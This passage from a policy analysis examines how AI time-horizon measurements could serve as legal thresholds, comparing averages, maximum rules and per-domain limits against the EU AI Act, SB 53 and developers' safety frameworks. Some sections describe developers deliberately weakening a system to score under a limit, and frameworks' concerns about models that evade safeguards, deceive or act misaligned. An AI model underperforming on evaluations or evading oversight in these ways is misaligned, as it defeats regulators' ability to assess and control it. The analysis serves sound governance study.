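Hours are units with a true zero, but Lewis doubts that capability is proportional to them. In the figures he uses, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to minutes, that one update would have added more capability than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. If so, the logarithm of the horizon is a better guide to capability than the horizon itself.

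This argument does little to weaken the software version of the headline number. A legal limit only has to separate the systems above it from those below it, so the scale only has to put systems in the right order. A four-hour limit divides systems the same way whether the regulator records hours, logarithms of hours or any other scale that keeps that order.

The choice of scale matters much more for an average, because it can reverse the order of two systems. Suppose a second invented system has a horizon of three hours in all five domains. The general agent ranks higher on the arithmetic mean (5.1 hours to three) but lower on the geometric mean (1.6 hours to three). The arithmetic mean treats every extra hour as an equal gain in capability, while the geometric mean treats every doubling as an equal gain. The ranking is unjustified unless one of these assumptions is justified.

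Lewis's suggestion about logarithms favors the geometric mean, but not decisively, because Fithian's reanalysis of software tasks found that doublings of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty either. The median is safer only if task length and difficulty are related in the same way in every domain. In that case, converting the horizons to difficulty doesn't change which one is in the middle. But if an hour-long science task is easier for AI systems than a 30-minute browsing task, the order of the agent's horizons doesn't match the order of its abilities, and the middle horizon has no special meaning.

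But averages of uneven scales often give sensible results, as Lewis concedes for human IQ scores. If one system has a longer horizon than another in every domain, it also has higher arithmetic and geometric means, whatever the weights. The correlations that Epoch AI found suggest that many pairs of general-purpose models, especially from different years, come close to this. The choice of mean and weights affects the ranking mainly for systems with very uneven profiles, which are the systems for which a law most needs a reliable answer.

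A legislature could defend its average as a convention rather than a measurement of capability. Laws rely on other conventions, such as consumer price indices. This defense is fair, but the convention still has to suit the law's purpose. Weighting horizons by hours worked might suit a law about labor markets, because employers pay for time, though Lewis notes that even there the link between horizons and economic value is loose. For a law about dangerous autonomy, nobody has shown that any particular average tracks the danger.

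### How developers could shape the number

Developers want high scores on ordinary benchmarks, and Epoch AI warns that they can train for particular tests or publish only their best results. Under a legal limit, developers would want a low number instead, and how they could get one would depend on which version of the headline number the law used.

If the headline number measured performance on software tasks, a developer could submit a version of the system with weaker programming tools or less computing power, then restore the full version after the test. A developer that didn't want software customers could permanently suppress the system's programming skill and leave its other abilities intact.

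With a geometric mean, the easiest way to get under the limit is to make the agent worse in its weakest domain. If the developer of the general agent degraded its mouse control until its computer-use horizon fell from ten minutes to six seconds, the geometric mean would drop from 1.6 hours to 38 minutes. A law with a one-hour limit would then no longer apply, although the agent could still do 16-hour software tasks. A horizon of zero in any domain makes the geometric mean zero, so a regulator would need to set a minimum value for each domain.

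This trick would lower the arithmetic mean by only two minutes, so the developer would instead have to lower the agent's software horizon from 16 hours to a little over ten. That drop is less than a halving and well within METR's margin of error at such lengths, so a regulator could hardly tell deliberate underperformance from noise.

Regulators could reduce these problems by testing systems themselves, with the best tools available. Epoch AI already runs some of its own evaluations to offset selective reporting. But a single number would still give every developer the same narrow target. The Institute for Law & AI paper cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

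### Compute thresholds and their backup criteria

Some laws already use one headline number, training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Such a model counts as having systemic risk, and its provider has extra duties.

Developers can estimate compute before training starts, so they know early whether the law will apply, but they can't measure a time horizon until the model exists. Compute is also the same number whatever the model is used for, unlike a time horizon. Its main weakness, according to the Institute for Law & AI paper, is that it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A software time horizon measures capability more directly, at least in software.

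The EU combines a compute threshold with individual designation, which the EU AI Act's *Recital 111* describes as a complement to the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It must consider the seven criteria in the Act's *Annex XIII*, which include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the size and quality of the training data, the amount of compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, benchmark results, and the number of users.

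These criteria address several weaknesses of the headline number. Benchmark results let the Commission cover a model that became highly capable through better training methods instead of more compute. The types of input and output can indicate unusual abilities that a general measure would miss. User numbers address a different problem, a model with ordinary capabilities whose failures are more harmful because many people use it. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a Joint Research Centre study proposing the number of users as a key indicator.

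The recital also lists a model's level of autonomy among the factors to consider in an overall assessment. The Commission could therefore treat a time horizon as evidence without a new statute, and could look at horizons in several domains without averaging them.

Designating models individually takes time and judgment, and a company can't predict a designation as easily as it can count operations. Designation also only adds models to those above the threshold, so it doesn't exempt models that the number covers unnecessarily.

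California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, is simpler. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It has no equivalent of the EU's backup criteria in Annex XIII, so a highly capable model trained with less compute is not covered unless the legislature changes the definition. Under the law, a state agency recommends updates every year.

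California had considered a broader approach in SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed. The May 2024 version also covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This clause would have served much the same purpose as Annex XIII's capability criteria. After complaints that the bill would hold back innovation, legislators removed the clause and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million.

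A headline time horizon would need backup criteria for the same reasons. If a four-hour software limit created a presumption, backup criteria would still let a regulator designate the biology system with its 40-hour horizon in scientific work, or a system whose developer had suppressed its programming skill. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes a form of two-stage rule that pairs capability triggers with safety benchmarks.

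Backup criteria also give a regulator something to use if the headline measure stops working. In the 1990s and early 2000s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many operations per second it could theoretically perform. Ordinary computers became so fast that the government had to raise the limit repeatedly, and eventually the measure became obsolete, which left the controls largely ineffective for several years. The software horizon already has a similar problem, because the newest systems are becoming too capable for METR's test suite to measure well.

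## What happens if the longest horizon in any domain decides?

Under the maximum rule, a system's longest time horizon in any tested domain decides its legal status. With a four-hour limit, the rule covers both the hypothetical general agent, because of its 16-hour software horizon, and the hypothetical biology system, because of its 40-hour horizon in scientific work.

The maximum rule would change little for the leading general-purpose models. Their longest measured horizons are in software and similar fields, so a rule that used a headline number based on software would usually give the same result. The two rules would differ mainly for systems that are much better at something other than software, so the case for the maximum rule depends on how a law should treat these specialized systems.

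### Why one strong skill might be enough

Some harms need only one strong skill. A criminal who wants an AI system to break into a hospital's network doesn't need it to be able to book a flight. If the system is bad at operating a screen, the criminal can do that part.

Uneven progress is another reason for the rule. OpenAI's first policy on catastrophic risks, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), committed the company to act when risk rose in any one category, even if the others hadn't changed. OpenAI considered this safer because abilities in different domains may improve at different rates.

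Skill at hacking can also weaken the limits on what a model does in other domains. In its revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI warns about models that can both bypass its technical safeguards and act for long periods without direction. Such a model could compromise the company's ability to track and reduce all other risks.

The maximum rule is also harder to manipulate than an average. The developer of the general agent could lower its geometric mean by ruining its mouse control, but that wouldn't affect its longest horizon. To get under a four-hour limit, the developer would have to weaken the agent in both software and mathematics, which are probably the skills customers pay for.

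But other harms need several skills at once, so the weakest skill matters most. Suppose a plan requires two hours of software work and two hours of operating ordinary programs through the screen. With a slope of 0.6 in both domains, the general agent would have about an 86% chance of completing the first part and about a 10% chance of completing the second. If the two outcomes are independent, its chance of completing both is about 9%. The maximum rule uses only the software horizon, so it overstates the danger of plans like this one.

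### The theorem prover

The main objection to the maximum rule is that it covers specialist systems that seem fairly safe. For example, a theorem prover, a program that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, might have a 60-hour horizon in mathematics and no ability in any other domain. The rule would treat it as more autonomous than the general agent, even though it can't send an email or spend money and a computer checks every step of its proofs. It may not be entirely harmless, since someone could use it to look for flaws in encryption, but its long horizon is little evidence of whether it could act independently in the world.

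The chess programs of the early 1990s would be another awkward case. If a regulator tested them on chess and used Besiroglu's speculative conversion, it would have to treat them as highly autonomous.

A rule based on the longest horizon in any domain conflicts with proposals to confine AI to tools. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should prevent the development of AI that combines great autonomy, generality and intelligence, and should encourage "Tool AI" that stays under human control. He counts AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, among the least problematic kinds of AI because it is capable but narrow and very controllable, and he wants scientists to have powerful specialist tools. The rule would put the same burdens on many of these tools as on the systems he wants to stop.

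Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) make a broader criticism in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. They think regulators should generally focus on how people use AI and how it affects them. They warn that rules based on a model's technical properties tend to cover some harmless systems and miss some harmful ones. A compute threshold, for example, could cover a climate model but miss a bot that spreads misinformation. They accept technical measures as a last resort, if rules on use are impractical, the risk is severe and plausible, and the benefits outweigh the harms. These conditions could justify a maximum rule for hacking or weapons research, but would hardly justify one for theorem proving.

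### Adding a test of generality

A legislature could keep the maximum rule and exempt narrow systems. Aguirre's proposal shows how this might work, although he doesn't use time horizons. He sorts systems into risk tiers by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence.

Strong autonomy means that a system can carry out tasks with many steps, or complex actions that matter in the real world, without much human oversight. A system also qualifies if someone could easily give it this ability. Strong generality means that a system has a wide range of uses, including tasks its developers didn't specifically train it for, and a significant ability to learn new tasks. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at whatever the system does best. A general model must match them in many kinds of work.

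| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | No requirements | No requirements |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirements | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, and features such as a kill switch that nobody can remove |
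| RT-4 | Above 10^27 operations in training or 10^20 per second in use | Prohibited until countries agree to raise the cap | Prohibited until countries agree to raise the cap |

The theorem prover is strong in intelligence and weak in generality. Its autonomy is debatable because a long proof takes many steps but may not count as relevant to the real world. It would therefore belong in RT-1 or RT-2, depending on whether a court considered such a proof relevant.

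Under Aguirre's definition of intelligence, specialists are judged by what they do best, which is a maximum rule, but a general model must match experts across a broad range of tasks. If a legislature borrowed this definition, the general agent might fail that test because it is so poor at operating a screen. It would then fall in RT-2 and have lighter duties than a system with more even skills. The maximum rule is meant to prevent a general system's weak skills from reducing its duties in this way.

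Aguirre's proposal on liability is separate from the tiers. He would make developers of highly general, capable and autonomous systems pay for any harm those systems cause, even if nobody was at fault. The developer of a narrow system could return to ordinary fault-based liability by submitting a safety case to an agency or an accredited auditor. A system counts as narrow if its developer designed and trained it specifically for a fixed and quite limited range of tasks.

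The theorem prover should easily qualify for this exemption, but the biology system might qualify too. Aguirre writes in a footnote to his tiers that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive, but he doesn't say which other uses deserve the same treatment. An exemption for narrow systems therefore solves the theorem prover problem but weakens the rule's main advantage, its coverage of dangerous specialized systems. To keep that advantage, the legislature would have to list the domains where the exemption doesn't apply.

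### How much testing the exemption needs

A regulator can stop testing once it finds a domain in which the system exceeds the limit, unless the law exempts narrow systems. In that case, the regulator also has to establish whether the system is narrow. A statute might define a narrow system as one with a horizon of less than ten minutes in every domain but one, and the regulator would again need to test every domain.

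This testing could be much cheaper than measuring long horizons. Fifty ten-minute tasks take one person about eight hours, so having three people each attempt the whole set would take about 25 hours of work in total. At $150 an hour, that costs about $3,750, compared with roughly $380,000 for the human attempts behind METR's 2025 software horizons. The regulator would still have to write the tasks and check that longer ones are harder for AI systems.

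Proving that a system is narrow is the harder problem. A few good results are enough to show that a system is general, but bad results can't prove that it is narrow, because it could still do well in a domain for which nobody has built a test. Aguirre puts the burden of proof on the developer, which makes sense because the developer knows what it trained the system on.

Some systems can work in only one domain because of their design. A program that accepts only protein sequences and returns only protein shapes can't write software, however good it is at predicting shapes. Wang and colleagues point out that evaluators can test such task-specific systems well because they know what the inputs are and how the outputs will be used.

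Many specialist systems, however, start as general models and then get extra training in one field. Wang and colleagues still class these as general-purpose. Aguirre expects developers to mix the two approaches, for instance by spending half of a computing budget on general training and half on a narrow range of tasks. A theorem prover built this way might also write emails and computer programs. A sensible exemption would therefore be automatic only if the system's inputs and outputs confine it to its field, and would otherwise require the developer to test it in other domains.

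An exemption would also encourage developers to split general systems into narrow parts. Wang and colleagues describe a similar response to European rules on crops altered with recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers turned instead to chemicals and radiation, which cause random genetic changes and can produce the same commercial traits. An AI developer could sell a programming model, a browsing model and a biology model, each exempt as a narrow system, with software that passes work between them. Aguirre favors systems made of parts if people can understand and control the whole, but he acknowledges that the whole can be highly general even when no part is. To prevent this kind of avoidance, the law would have to treat connected models as one system. Under the plain maximum rule, splitting a system would help the developer little, because any part with a long horizon would still exceed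 the limit.

### The largest of several noisy estimates

The second objection to the maximum rule is that it tends to overestimate a system's ability, even if each measurement is equally likely to be too high or too low. Every measured horizon contains some error, and the longest of several is more likely than the others to be an overestimate.

Suppose a system's true horizon is two hours in every domain and the legal limit is four hours. Suppose also that 95% of measurements fall within a factor of two of the truth, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. (These numbers are invented.) Then 2.5% of measurements are above four hours and 2.5% are below one hour. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n domains wrongly exceeds the limit is:

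1 − 0.975^n

The chance is 2.5% for one domain, 12% for five, and 22% for ten. Although the true horizon is two hours in every domain, the longest measured horizon would typically be about three hours with five domains and 3.4 hours with ten.

Errors in different domains are probably related, which makes a false trigger less likely. For example, if the regulator uses a poor scaffold in every test, all the measured horizons will be too short. The table shows how the chance of a false trigger depends on the correlation between errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always move together.

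| Domains tested | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 12% | 9% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 22% | 14% | 2.5% |

The true correlation is unknown, but it is probably well below 1, because some errors clearly affect only one domain, such as errors in METR's guesses about how long contestants spend on each AIME question.

The margin of error may also be wider than a factor of two, as METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is in both directions. If the 95% margin were a factor of four, the chance of a false trigger would be 16% in one domain. With independent errors, it would be 59% across five domains and 83% across ten.

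However, real systems rarely have the same horizon in every domain. If a domain's true horizon were 30 minutes, a test would have to overestimate it eightfold to reach four hours, which almost never happens when the margin of error is a factor of two. If only three domains were close to the limit, as software, mathematics contests and science questions might be, and the errors were independent, the chance of a false trigger would be about 7%.

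Dividing domains more finely makes the bias worse. If a regulator split software into ten kinds of work, it would compare ten estimates instead of one, and each would be based on fewer tasks and so have a wider margin of error.

A domain where longer tasks are hardly harder for AI systems could distort the maximum even more. If office writing counted as a domain, the success rates that Mertens and colleagues found would put the best systems of mid-2024 far above a four-hour limit, even though their horizon in that domain means very little. A domain should therefore count toward the maximum only if it passes a test like METR's of how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

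A regulator could reduce the chance of a false trigger by raising the limit as it adds domains. To keep the chance at 2.5% in the original example, it would need a limit of about five hours with five independent domains and 5.4 hours with ten. But a higher limit also lets through more systems that really exceed four hours.

Retesting seems better, because the regulator has to repeat only the test that triggered the rule. If the second test uses new tasks and its errors are independent of the first test's, the chance that any one of five domains exceeds the limit twice is only about 0.3%. But a system with a true horizon of five hours in one domain and very short ones elsewhere would escape the rule 46% of the time if it had to exceed the limit twice, compared with 26% after a single test. A legislature that worried more about missing a dangerous system than about restricting a harmless one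 might prefer a single test.

### Adding domains

Adding a domain can make the maximum rule stricter but never looser, because the longest of six horizons is never shorter than the longest of the first five. If the law used the average horizon instead, adding a domain could make the rule stricter or looser.

If the longest horizon in any domain decides, regulators have a reason to keep adding domains. An agency is likely to face more blame for a disaster it failed to prevent than for restrictions that proved unnecessary, and each new domain reduces the risk of missing something. Removing a domain would look like relaxing the law. The law could cover more systems over time while the four-hour limit stayed the same.

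If the longest horizon decides, a new test can bring a system under the law but can never remove it, so developers have reason to oppose new benchmarks, withhold their own results and dispute estimates of how long the tasks take people. This is a serious drawback, since regulators already lack good data outside software. If the law used an average instead, developers would at least welcome tests on which their systems do badly.

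A legislature could limit both problems by setting conditions for adding a domain. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Chess would fail these conditions, and theorem proving probably would too, unless someone showed that it threatened encryption. Biological research could pass. If only domains that met the conditions counted, the rule would exclude the theorem prover and cover the biology system without any test of generality. Choosing domains this way would have the same effect as Aguirre's exemption, though the agency would have to defend each choice.

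### OpenAI's overall rating

OpenAI's 2023 framework is the clearest precedent for the maximum rule, although it rated risks instead of time horizons. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safety measures, in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. It could deploy a model only if every rating after safety measures was medium or lower, and could continue developing one only if every such rating was high or lower.

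The rule decided the rating of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card* reports that the model scored low in three categories and borderline medium in persuasion. OpenAI set a model's overall risk at its highest risk in any category, so it rated GPT-4o medium overall.

The evidence behind that rating was mixed. beSpacific's *OpenAI says its latest GPT-4o model is ‘medium’ risk*, a repost of a report by The Verge, says that some of the model's writing samples changed readers' opinions more than human writing did, but that its samples weren't more persuasive overall. A borderline result in one category became a "medium" for the whole model. This shows how a maximum can hide uncertainty in the result that decides it, though it doesn't prove that the rating was too high.

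The rating had little practical effect, because OpenAI could deploy models rated medium. A forum post also titled *GPT-4o system card* complained that the medium thresholds "don't matter at all". By contrast, in one of the 2023 framework's example scenarios, a high risk in persuasion alone stops the deployment of a new model until safety measures bring the risk down to medium. Those measures could include releasing the model only to trusted users. A law with a maximum rule could similarly let a developer address the one skill that triggered it without changing the rest of the system.

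OpenAI replaced this framework in April 2025. It dropped the low and medium levels because they hadn't affected how it applied the framework, and kept two thresholds, High and Critical. It also reduced the four categories to three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Persuasion, which had decided GPT-4o's rating, didn't meet the new conditions for tracking a capability. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI would handle it through other policies.

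The new framework gives no overall rating, and its list of changes doesn't explain why. One likely reason is that duties now differ by category, so staff could no longer tell from an overall "High" what to do. A High capability in biology requires stronger security and safeguards against misuse, while a High capability in self-improvement requires only stronger security.

OpenAI kept the maximum rule for the most serious cases. If a model reaches the Critical level in any one category, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, no matter how weak the model is in the other two.

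## What happens if each domain has its own threshold?

With domain thresholds, the law sets a separate time-horizon limit for each domain, and a system that exceeds a limit takes on duties for that kind of work. Suppose the limits were eight hours in software and two hours in scientific work (both numbers are invented). The general agent, with horizons of 16 hours in software and one hour in science, would have duties when it wrote software but not when it worked on a scientific problem. The biology system, with its 40-hour horizon in scientific work, would have duties for that work but not for software. The theorem prover would have no duties unless the legislature set a limit for mathematics.

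With separate thresholds, the law could match a company's duties to the domain. Above the software limit, a company might need a person to review code the system wrote before anyone used it. Above the biology limit, it might have to check who its customers are and screen their requests. A headline number or a maximum rule gives the whole system one legal status, so a law based on either can't easily vary the duties by domain.

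### Why the limits would differ

An hour of unsupervised work can do much more damage in some domains than in others. A mistake in a spreadsheet usually stays there until somebody corrects it, while an hour inside a hospital's network could shut down the wards. A legislature could turn this difference into numbers by estimating the length, L, of the shortest project it fears in a domain, and choosing the chance, q, of unaided success that it will tolerate. METR's curve then gives the limit on the 50% horizon:

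h = L × 2^(ln(q/(1 − q))/b)

For a 20-hour project and a slope, b, of 0.6, the limit is 20 hours if the legislature tolerates a 50% chance of success, about four hours if it tolerates 20%, and 40 minutes if it tolerates 5%. With a slope of 1.2, the 5% tolerance gives a limit of about three hours and 40 minutes. Two domains that worry the legislature equally may therefore need different limits, because success falls faster with task length in one of them.

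The law should tolerate a lower chance of success where someone can easily try again after a failure, as hackers often can. The length of the feared project is much harder to settle. The longest task in AISI's cyber tests takes an expert 12 hours, but nobody has shown whether a catastrophic attack would take more or less time than that.

### Separate categories in developers' policies

Some AI developers already have safety policies with separate thresholds for separate dangers. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. So future laws could well adopt these policies' categories.

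The table lists the High thresholds in OpenAI's April 2025 framework and the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. A misaligned system is one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

| Category | What triggers it | What the company undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: biology and chemistry | Meaningful help for novices in making a known biological or chemical threat | Stronger security; safeguards against misuse before release |
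| OpenAI: cybersecurity | Automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automated discovery and use of software flaws | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI: AI self-improvement | Help equal to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Stronger security |
| Anthropic: known chemical and biological weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Filters on dangerous requests, access controls and security |
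| Anthropic: new chemical and biological weapons | Replacing the few specialists whose expertise a well-funded team would otherwise need | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses |
| Anthropic: misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Heavy reliance on a system with wide access and some capacity for independent action and deception | Public reports on capabilities, monitoring and risk |
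| Anthropic: automated research | Replacing all of its researchers at comparable cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Security research, detailed logs of AI development and outside review |

None of these triggers is set in working hours. The closest concept in OpenAI's framework is "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions that is enough to cause one of the tracked harms. OpenAI treats it as a research topic and sets no separate threshold for it. If a model has reached High or Critical in any of the three tracked categories, staff must also report on safeguards against misalignment. A legislature could follow this approach by applying strict limits on time horizons only in domains where a system's skills are already dangerous.

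OpenAI's categories may soon change. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company began rewriting the framework in 2026 because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds. No finished replacement is known.

### Anthropic's checkpoint of two to eight hours

Anthropic once had something much closer to a domain threshold in hours. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May of that year, included a checkpoint for models that could do "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks" on their own. The company reasoned that a model below the checkpoint could not have reached either of its two thresholds for automated AI research. The lower threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely.

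By the time a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic aimed to have met, or nearly met, its standard for protecting models against theft by criminals and other non-government attackers. It would also publish an update and begin testing for the full research thresholds. The checkpoint used a limit in one domain, software, as an inexpensive early warning about another.

A statute would need more detail than Anthropic's wording, which doesn't specify a success rate, whose working time counts, or how wide a "wide range" is.

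The checkpoint also became outdated quickly. Less than a year later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, so a law with a similar checkpoint would have needed a new test within a year. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level researcher threshold, but acknowledged that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. The thresholds in its July 2026 policy contain no figure in hours.

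### Harms are not kinds of work

The main problem with these precedents is that they define their categories by harm, while time horizons are measured for kinds of work. A single cyberattack can involve writing code, browsing the target's website and sending its employees convincing emails. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy includes tricking people when the plan requires it. The same software skill contributes to cyberattacks, AI research and much harmless office work. Many of the weapons thresholds also concern how much a model helps people, which a time horizon doesn't measure.

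The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that helps companies show compliance with the AI Act, also bases its categories on harms. Published in July 2025, it names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign its safety chapter must define measurable tiers of model capability for each risk. A company could define a tier for cyber offence as a time horizon in hours, but software, browsing and scientific work are not on the list of risks.

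The main definition in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 covered large models that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk. The examples were helping non-experts make weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. The order had several triggers but attached the same reporting requirements to all of them, so it was closer to a maximum rule than to domain thresholds.

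These policies show that an organization can maintain several triggers with different duties, but not that it can sort an AI system's work into software, browsing and science and regulate each separately.

### When one domain triggers duties for the whole system

A threshold in one domain can still lead to restrictions in all of them. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI responded with isolated testing environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. It also paused any work with Astra that didn't meet the new requirements, and began monitoring for risky actions in every use of the model as an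 agent. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level, and began a limited release.

Some of these measures can't apply to cybersecurity alone. A thief who steals the weights gets all of the model's skills, and a pause in training delays its improvement at everything. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) puts the extra computing cost of the new monitoring at about 20%. Users who never ask about hacking presumably bear some of that cost.

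Other measures can apply to a single domain. A company can refuse advanced hacking requests, or limit them to approved customers, and still let everyone use the model for accounting. Domain thresholds therefore work best for duties about how people use a system. For duties about its training or storage, they have much the same effect as a maximum rule.

OpenAI's newest account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), organizes them by stage rather than by kind of work. The three stages are research, use by employees and release to the public. At each stage, the company asks whether its protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. In the research stage, it trains its most advanced models without live internet access, regardless of how well they can browse.

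### The comparison with self-driving cars

Driving automation offers a precedent for tying levels of autonomy to the conditions of the work. The engineering body SAE International defines six levels in its standard J3016, from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere a person could. A level describes an automated feature, not the whole car, and applies only within that feature's "operational design domain", the conditions the manufacturer designed it for. These might include motorways, dry weather and speeds below a certain limit.

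One car can therefore have a level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams and only level 2 assistance in town. The level 3 feature drives by itself but may prompt the person to take over, while with level 2 assistance the person must watch the road throughout. By analogy, an AI agent could be allowed to work alone on software but need a person's approval to use a company's payment system.

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025) applies lessons from self-driving cars to legal responsibility for AI agents. Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. The manufacturer or software developer is responsible instead. The paper proposes five levels of autonomy for AI agents, with responsibility shifting from users to developers as users lose control.

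Their levels are less suited to domain thresholds than those of J3016, the car standard. They place agents with a few narrow tasks at the bottom and agents with broad, open-ended goals at the top, so each agent has one level. J3016 separates the level from the range of conditions, so a shuttle that drives itself along a single fixed route can be at level 4.

The comparison with cars has limits. Soder and colleagues acknowledge that cars work in a "somewhat bounded domain", and that rules for particular uses become more complicated when a general-purpose system can work in many settings. A car can detect rain or the end of a motorway, but an agent fixing a program might read a website, open a spreadsheet and search a genetic database within a few minutes, with no clear sign that it has changed domains.

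J3016 levels are also based on what the manufacturer designed a feature to do, while a law based on time horizons would need to measure what a system can do. Unlike a car in a storm, an AI agent can sometimes get around its weakest domain by writing a computer program.

### Who draws the boundaries

A company can redraw its categories at any time. In 2025, OpenAI divided its old category of model autonomy into self-improvement, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, and kept a threshold only for the first. It also stopped tracking persuasion. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* points instead to rules for its models' behavior, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Three months later, the EU's code listed harmful manipulation as one of its four risks. Both choices are defensible, but a highly persuasive model would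 face a threshold under the code and none under OpenAI's framework.

Either the legislature or an agency would have to write the definition. A definition in a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court. An agency usually has more technical expertise and can change a definition more easily. The Institute for Law & AI paper describes a common compromise, in which the legislature writes a general definition and authorizes an agency to fill in the details.

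In the United States, that authorization would need careful wording. Until 2024, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and courts now decide for themselves which reading is best.

The paper gives the example of small electric motors, which the Department of Energy defined in 2010 as motors of between 0.25 and three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor of more than one horsepower wasn't small, but the court sided with the department because the statute was ambiguous and the definition was reasonable. The department would have a weaker case today. An AI agency could face the same kind of lawsuit if it classified a program that designs DNA sequences as scientific work and the developer insisted it was software.

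An agency also needs authority to change more than the number of hours. The paper warns that an agency allowed to update a compute threshold might not be able to switch to another measure after a technical breakthrough. Likewise, an agency allowed to adjust only the hours might be unable to add a domain, split one, or use a success rate where a time horizon means little. Congress could grant all these powers explicitly, but a broader grant increases the risk that a court will decide Congress has delegated too much.

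These choices would matter because success rates vary widely even within OpenAI's research work. If an agency put writing inference code and monitoring training runs in the same domain, the developer would argue about the mix of tasks. If the agency separated them, it would need two sets of tests.

### Domains that nobody tests

A domain threshold has no effect until somebody measures the system in that domain. For example, Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets a threshold for automated research in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. But for now, the company tests its systems only on AI research.

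Anthropic gives sensible reasons. AI research probably suits the systems' current strengths, and the company finds it easier to assess than the other fields. Automated AI research could also speed up progress so much that the other dangers would soon follow. Skill at AI research may therefore provide an early warning for a general-purpose model, but it would give little warning of a specialist system that was excellent at designing weapons and mediocre at AI research.

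A law has to say what happens in a domain that has no test. If the domain is unrestricted until a test exists, developers benefit from the lack of one and will have little interest in helping to build it. If the law treats a system as above the limit until tests show otherwise, developers have a reason to pay for tests, but a harmless product may have to wait for them.

Anthropic's 2025 policy took the second approach for the dangers it covered. If the company couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. This is reasonable for a few serious dangers, but it would be excessive for every kind of work a general model might do, including translating poetry and planning a kitchen.

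A law on AI could take a middle course modeled on US chemicals law. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, as the Institute for Law & AI paper describes it, a company needs a license to make a new chemical, and any chemical missing from the Environmental Protection Agency's list counts as new. The AI law could set up a similar list of tested domains and require a company to notify the regulator before marketing a system for serious work in a domain not on the list. The rule could cover a company that advertises an agent for running power stations, but not a customer who quietly uses a general agent for the same purpose.

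### What each set of timed tasks would cost

A regulator may only need to know whether a system's time horizon is above or below the limit, so it could concentrate on tasks of about that length. METR, by contrast, needs ever longer tasks because it wants to know how far the best systems can go.

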